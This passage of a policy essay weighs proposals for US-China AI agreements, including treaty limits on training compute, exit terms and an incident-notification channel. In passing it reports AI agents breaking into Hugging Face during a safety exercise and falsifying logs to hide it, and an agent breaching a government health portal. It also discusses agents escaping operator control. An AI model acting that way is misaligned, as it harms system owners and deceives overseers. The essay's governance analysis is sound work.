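An American president could try something similar with AI. He could, for example, order the armed forces not to release hacking agents that act without human approval, publish the government's framework for reviewing frontier models, and invite President Xi to do the same within a month. But Bush's orders covered his own government's weapons, whereas limits on companies' training would need authority from Congress. Xi could probably order companies to stop training more easily than Trump could, so he might offer more than Trump could match.

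### What the main proposals would need

The most demanding proposal is the US-China agreement to prevent superintelligence that Scher and colleagues drafted at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). Under the fifteen articles described in MIRI's *Summary*, an Executive Council, at first only the two countries, would make decisions unanimously. A technical body under the council would track chips, monitor training and update the agreement's thresholds.

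Training that used more than 10²² operations would need approval from both American and Chinese inspectors on site. Training above 10²⁴ operations would be illegal. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that training DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model released in January 2025, took about four times that many operations. The ban would therefore cover new models well behind the current frontier.

This draft would need a binding agreement and a far-reaching statute. Senators would probably insist on an Article II treaty, as they have said they would for major arms limits. MIRI's summary includes a requirement that each country create or empower an agency to enforce the research restrictions, but it leaves out how the United States would approve the agreement. In an emergency, the head of the technical body could change key thresholds for up to thirty days without the council's approval. This could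 cause particular trouble in American courts because it would let an international official briefly alter the rules for American companies.

Scher and colleagues acknowledge that the United States would give up its lead in AI under their proposed agreement. That alone could lead 34 senators to oppose it, enough to block a treaty.

The conditional AI safety treaty proposed by Scholefield and colleagues is less restrictive because it would let developers train models above a computing threshold if they passed audits. Government testing institutes would examine each model during development, and accredited private auditors could check the company's security and management. If an institute found an unacceptable risk, the host country would have to make the developer pause. The treaty would also cover military models, and Scholefield and colleagues consider both the United States and China essential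 to it.

In the United States, CAISI, the federal testing centre, would do the testing, and Congress would have to give some agency the power to demand access and order a pause. Scholefield and colleagues compare treaties, framework conventions (which set general duties and leave the details to later protocols) and voluntary standards. They choose a treaty because they consider the risks so severe, but they do not compare the different American procedures for approving one.

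A third plan would begin with countries that already cooperate. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2024) proposes an International AI Agency that would set safety standards, monitor compliance and help countries share the benefits of AI. Under an accompanying Secure Chips Agreement, members would not export large quantities of the most advanced chips to countries that failed to meet the agency's standards. Belfield expects the agency to consist of American allies, probably without China, because of US-China rivalry, Chinese objections to export controls and fears of espionage.

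Belfield's plan could start without Congress. A president already has authority over chip exports and could coordinate with allies through a political commitment, much as governments coordinate controls on military technology through the non-binding Wassenaar Arrangement. Compulsory inspections of American data centres would need a statute. Belfield focuses more on practical steps than on legal form. The first step is a chip registry, which could rely on reports from only six companies.

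The United States has since built part of such a group. On 15 November 2026 it announced a declaration with nine partners, who promised to work together against the theft and smuggling of AI technology, according to VOA's *US, nine partners sign SI supply chain accord ahead of Trump-Xi meeting* (2026). Japan and South Korea signed, but the list did not include the Netherlands or Taiwan, which Belfield counts among the five places that control the supply of advanced chips. The declaration protects the supply chain but does not require anyone to develop AI safely.

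McBride and Thierer (2025), in *The Trouble With AI Safety Treaties*, argue that the United States would do more for safety by staying ahead in AI than by accepting binding limits, which would let China catch up because authoritarian governments would either refuse to join or cheat. They doubt that countries with different political systems could agree on what "safe" AI means when people within one country cannot. Companies and governments would also be very unlikely to grant the access to models, data and code needed to check compliance.

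They call international dialogue on AI safety wise but think it would be foolish for the United States to accept "formally binding constraints". Their approach needs only unilateral policy, though it leaves room for a political commitment.

The objection about values is strong against a treaty that tries to define fair or trustworthy AI. It has little force against a cap on computing power or a duty to report accidents, because governments can count computing operations and report a break-in without sharing a political philosophy. The objection about access is harder to answer while neither government has agreed to admit inspectors.

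Recent events have also weakened their case for relying on American leadership. American companies were ahead in 2026 when nearly 700 agents built with OpenAI models broke into the AI platform Hugging Face during a safety exercise and tried to hide the break-in by falsifying logs, as VOA reported. Australia later said that an OpenAI agent had breached a government health data portal. A lead gives American companies some time to work on safety, but nothing obliges them to do so.

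### How limits on AI could end

Most proposals focus on the limits and give less detail about when to lift them. In *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, Finke (2026) examined when to lift a cap on the computing power used to train a model. Finke assumes that China and the NATO countries have joined, that a few less advanced countries have not, and that members have no technical way to switch off one another's chips.

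Finke reviewed the exit terms of agreements on nuclear and biological weapons, warships, climate and the ozone layer. None specified how to tell that the treaty had achieved its purpose and could end. The terms mostly covered members that wanted to leave early. START, for example, ran for fifteen years, could then be extended by five, and let a party leave on six months' notice if extraordinary events had endangered its supreme interests.

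An AI agreement would also need a way to loosen its limits, because its members would expect to resume development once it was safe. Finke looks for "relaxation conditions", which would raise the computing cap when members met them. A good condition would track the actual risk, leave countries some control over their own decisions, be easy to check and have worked in earlier treaties. Finke gives the most weight to tracking risk.

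The easiest conditions to check are poor measures of risk. A fixed date is unambiguous, but reaching it doesn't show that AI has become safer, and companies could spend the waiting period preparing to race. A period without accidents shows only that models under the cap are safe. Technical tests would be more informative but are hard to design. In one experiment that Finke describes, testers spent about 3,000 hours attacking a protected model, and none got harmful answers to all ten test questions. When the developers opened a similar challenge to the public, several people succeeded within five days.

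Finke would postpone the choice. The cap would apply for five years while a new organisation proposed conditions for relaxing it, which would have to cover catastrophic misuse, severe damage to society and AI systems that escape human control. If the members could not agree on the conditions in that time, they could extend the cap for two more years or end it. The proposal is based on the 1985 ozone convention, which committed governments to research before they agreed on limits in the Montreal Protocol. Finke starts with the limits instead because AI develops so much faster.

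Under Finke's version, the cap lapses unless every member agrees to extend it, so any one member can end it by refusing. This favours the member that most wants to resume, but it may be necessary to get that member to join. If the cap instead continued until every member agreed to relax it, any one member could keep it in place even after the danger had passed. Finke's version also suits American law if the treaty itself provides for extension. Biden extended New START by five years in 2021 without a new Senate vote because senators had already approved a text that allowed it.

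A member could also leave the agreement early, on four months' notice, if extraordinary events justified it. Finke bases the four months on a scenario in which a country outside the agreement obtains enough chips to train a model at the cap and starts building a data centre for them. The fastest construction of a frontier data centre so far took around four months, and the fastest planned for a gigawatt data centre will take twelve. A member that gave notice on the day construction started would be free of the cap at about the time the outsider could begin training. With a year's notice period, the outsider could have an eight-month head start.

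The calculation assumes that members notice the construction immediately. If they needed two months to find it, the outsider could start training two months before they were free to respond. The notice period should be shorter if construction gets faster, and could be longer if chips are reliably tracked. A four-month notice period would already be fairly short, at the 28th percentile of 86 agreements in an earlier study.

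Finke would not include a right to withdraw early if no outsider had a realistic chance of building frontier AI. One reason is the relative success of the 1922 Washington Naval Treaty, which no party could leave before the end of 1936. The treaty held until then, but Japan gave notice of withdrawal at the end of 1934, and a naval arms race followed.

MIRI's draft requires twelve months' notice of withdrawal so that the technical body has time to make sure the departing country does not keep the means to build superintelligence. Finke worries instead about members falling behind an outsider. A treaty could address both concerns by allowing a short notice period only when inspectors or intelligence agencies have found an outsider building a large data centre.

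The length of the notice period for withdrawal would also matter in Washington. With a four-month period, a president who gave notice on inauguration day in January would be free of the commitment by late May. A one-year period would give Congress time to hold hearings, withhold funding or pass its own law.

### Turning the "joint guardrails" into an agreement

The guardrails that Trump announced in November 2026 have no public text. BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026) reports that he and Xi discussed superintelligence but not how to define it. The incident channel is the easiest part to turn into a written agreement, because both governments have already committed to it in nearly identical sentences, quoted in *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026). The channel was not working by mid-November, when VOA reported that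 the two sides still relied largely on direct contact between senior officials.

**The definition.** A hypothetical agreement could define an incident as an event in which an AI system developed or operated in one country does any of the following:

- enters or disrupts a government system or critical infrastructure in the other country without permission, even if it does no damage
- causes or is likely to cause death, serious injury or major economic loss in the other country
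- escapes its operator's control and could reach computer systems in the other country before anyone stops it

The first part is based on a suggestion to VOA by Paul Triolo, a specialist in Chinese technology policy, that unauthorised access by an AI agent would be a likely trigger. It covers harmless intrusions because the other government might mistake one for an attack. The second reflects the view of Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution, a Washington think tank, that the two sides would focus on serious harm, such as an accidental cyberattack that shuts down a hospital. The third would cover uncontrollable agents, which Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent named as a possible subject for the talks, according to Yeni Şafak's *China calls US AI dialogue 'important pathway' for global governance*.

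Under this definition, the United States would not have had to tell China about the Hugging Face break-in unless the agents could have reached Chinese systems. It would have had to report an intrusion into a Chinese health portal like the one in Australia. In The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks*, the investor Stephen Wu asks whether a stolen model or a market crash would count. A crash would count if an AI system caused it and the losses in the other country were large, but theft alone would not. The United States would be reluctant to tell China that somebody had stolen an American model, especially if it suspected that the thief was Chinese.

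The duty to notify would also exclude deliberate government operations, since no government would announce its own cyberattack. Each side could ask whether a suspicious intrusion was an accident and get an answer within twelve hours. The answer might be a lie, but it would give officials something to check before they retaliated.

**Contact points**

Bill Bishop, who writes the China newsletter Sinocism, proposes in a plan he drafted with the AI model Astra that Bessent and Vice Premier He Lifeng lead a wider AI dialogue. The two officials have already discussed the notification mechanism and could take the political decisions, but the first call should go to an office that is always open. The US office could be the State Department's National and Nuclear Risk Reduction Center, which exchanges arms control notifications around the clock. In 2013 the United States and Russia agreed to use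 it for cyber incidents too.

China's foreign ministry could name a similar duty office. CAISI and the Cyberspace Administration of China could supply the technical staff that Triolo thinks the channel would need. Each duty office would have to answer within an hour and join a monthly test call. The test is worth having because China's defence ministry refused a call from the American defence secretary in February 2023, after the United States shot down a Chinese balloon.

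A notice would state when the incident began, which systems it affected, whether the operator had contained it and how the other side could block it. It would not include model weights or details of the model's training. Each government would keep the other's notices confidential. Triolo thinks the channel will last only if both sides protect sensitive information.

A sole executive agreement would suit this text, which would require the government to share what it knows. That falls within the president's power to conduct diplomacy. A close precedent is the September 1971 agreement in which the United States and the Soviet Union each promised to notify the other immediately of an accident that might involve a nuclear detonation. It took effect on signature, without a Senate vote.

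A political commitment would be almost as quick, but either side could drop it at once during a crisis, when it would be most useful. A binding agreement could require six months' notice of withdrawal. Neither side would need Finke's shorter period, because a duty to report accidents does not hold back either side's developers. Still, a legal duty does not guarantee that the other side will answer. In August 2022, China cancelled talks under an agreement on military safety at sea signed in 1998, to protest the House speaker's visit to Taiwan.

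The main weakness of the executive agreement is that the federal government can report only what companies tell it. Congress could address this by requiring major AI companies to report serious incidents. Triolo also says both countries would first need domestic rules of this kind.

Suppose an agreement requires the US government to notify China within six hours of learning of an incident, and an American developer discovers on 1 March that its agent has entered a hospital network in Shanghai. No federal law requires the developer to tell anyone. California's law generally allows fifteen days for reporting a critical safety incident, and an intrusion that injured nobody might not count as one. If the company reported to the state on 16 March and the state told the federal government the same day, China would hear about the intrusion more than two weeks after the developer discovered it. The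 United States would still have complied, because the six hours start only when the government learns of the incident.

If Congress approved the agreement by statute, it could require developers to report such incidents to CAISI within twelve hours. CAISI would know by midnight on 1 March, and China by six o'clock the next morning. The statute could also fund the duty office and fine companies that failed to report. It could specify which company information officials may share with China, which would help cautious officials because federal law makes it a crime for them to disclose trade secrets without legal authority.

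If a later president withdrew from the agreement, companies would still have to report to CAISI until Congress repealed the law. With those reports, the government could tell China about an accident voluntarily or restart the agreement quickly.

### Starting informally and formalising later

MIRI expects governments to reach its draft agreement in stages. The United States and China would first promise not to use AI for purposes such as attacks on critical infrastructure, and would begin tracking chips at home. They would then set up secure channels between senior officials and tell each other about major training runs in advance. They would agree on binding limits only after testing verification methods together. Belfield similarly notes that the International Atomic Energy Agency had only limited safeguards at first, and that its model agreement on inspections came thirteen years after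 its founding.

Small steps give each government evidence about the other. If China answered the test calls and promptly reported an embarrassing accident, American officials would have some reason to think it would keep a more demanding promise. They would learn much less about whether it would admit inspectors, because reporting an accident reveals far less than opening a data centre.

An informal commitment can also remove the reason to negotiate a binding one. The informal nuclear cuts of 1991 dealt with the most urgent danger, and 35 years later no treaty limits tactical nuclear weapons. When the Senate approved New START in 2010, it told the president to seek talks with Russia about these weapons, but no agreement followed. Russia came to rely more on them as its conventional forces weakened and might have refused a treaty in any case, so the success of the 1991 cuts was probably not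 the main reason there is no treaty.

Early steps towards an international regime can also be undone. In September 2024, Belfield counted US reporting rules among those steps, but four months later Trump revoked the executive order they were based on.

Secrecy is another problem for the incident agreement. Scholefield and colleagues think that people may support a treaty only after they have seen concrete harm, and they want incident reporting partly for that reason. But if both governments keep every notice confidential, the channel could work well for years without voters or legislators learning how often it had been used. The two governments could publish the number and general type of incidents each year and keep the details secret. They could also set a date, perhaps two years after signature, for deciding whether to ask Congress for a reporting law. The president could promise to propose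 one but could not promise that Congress would pass it.
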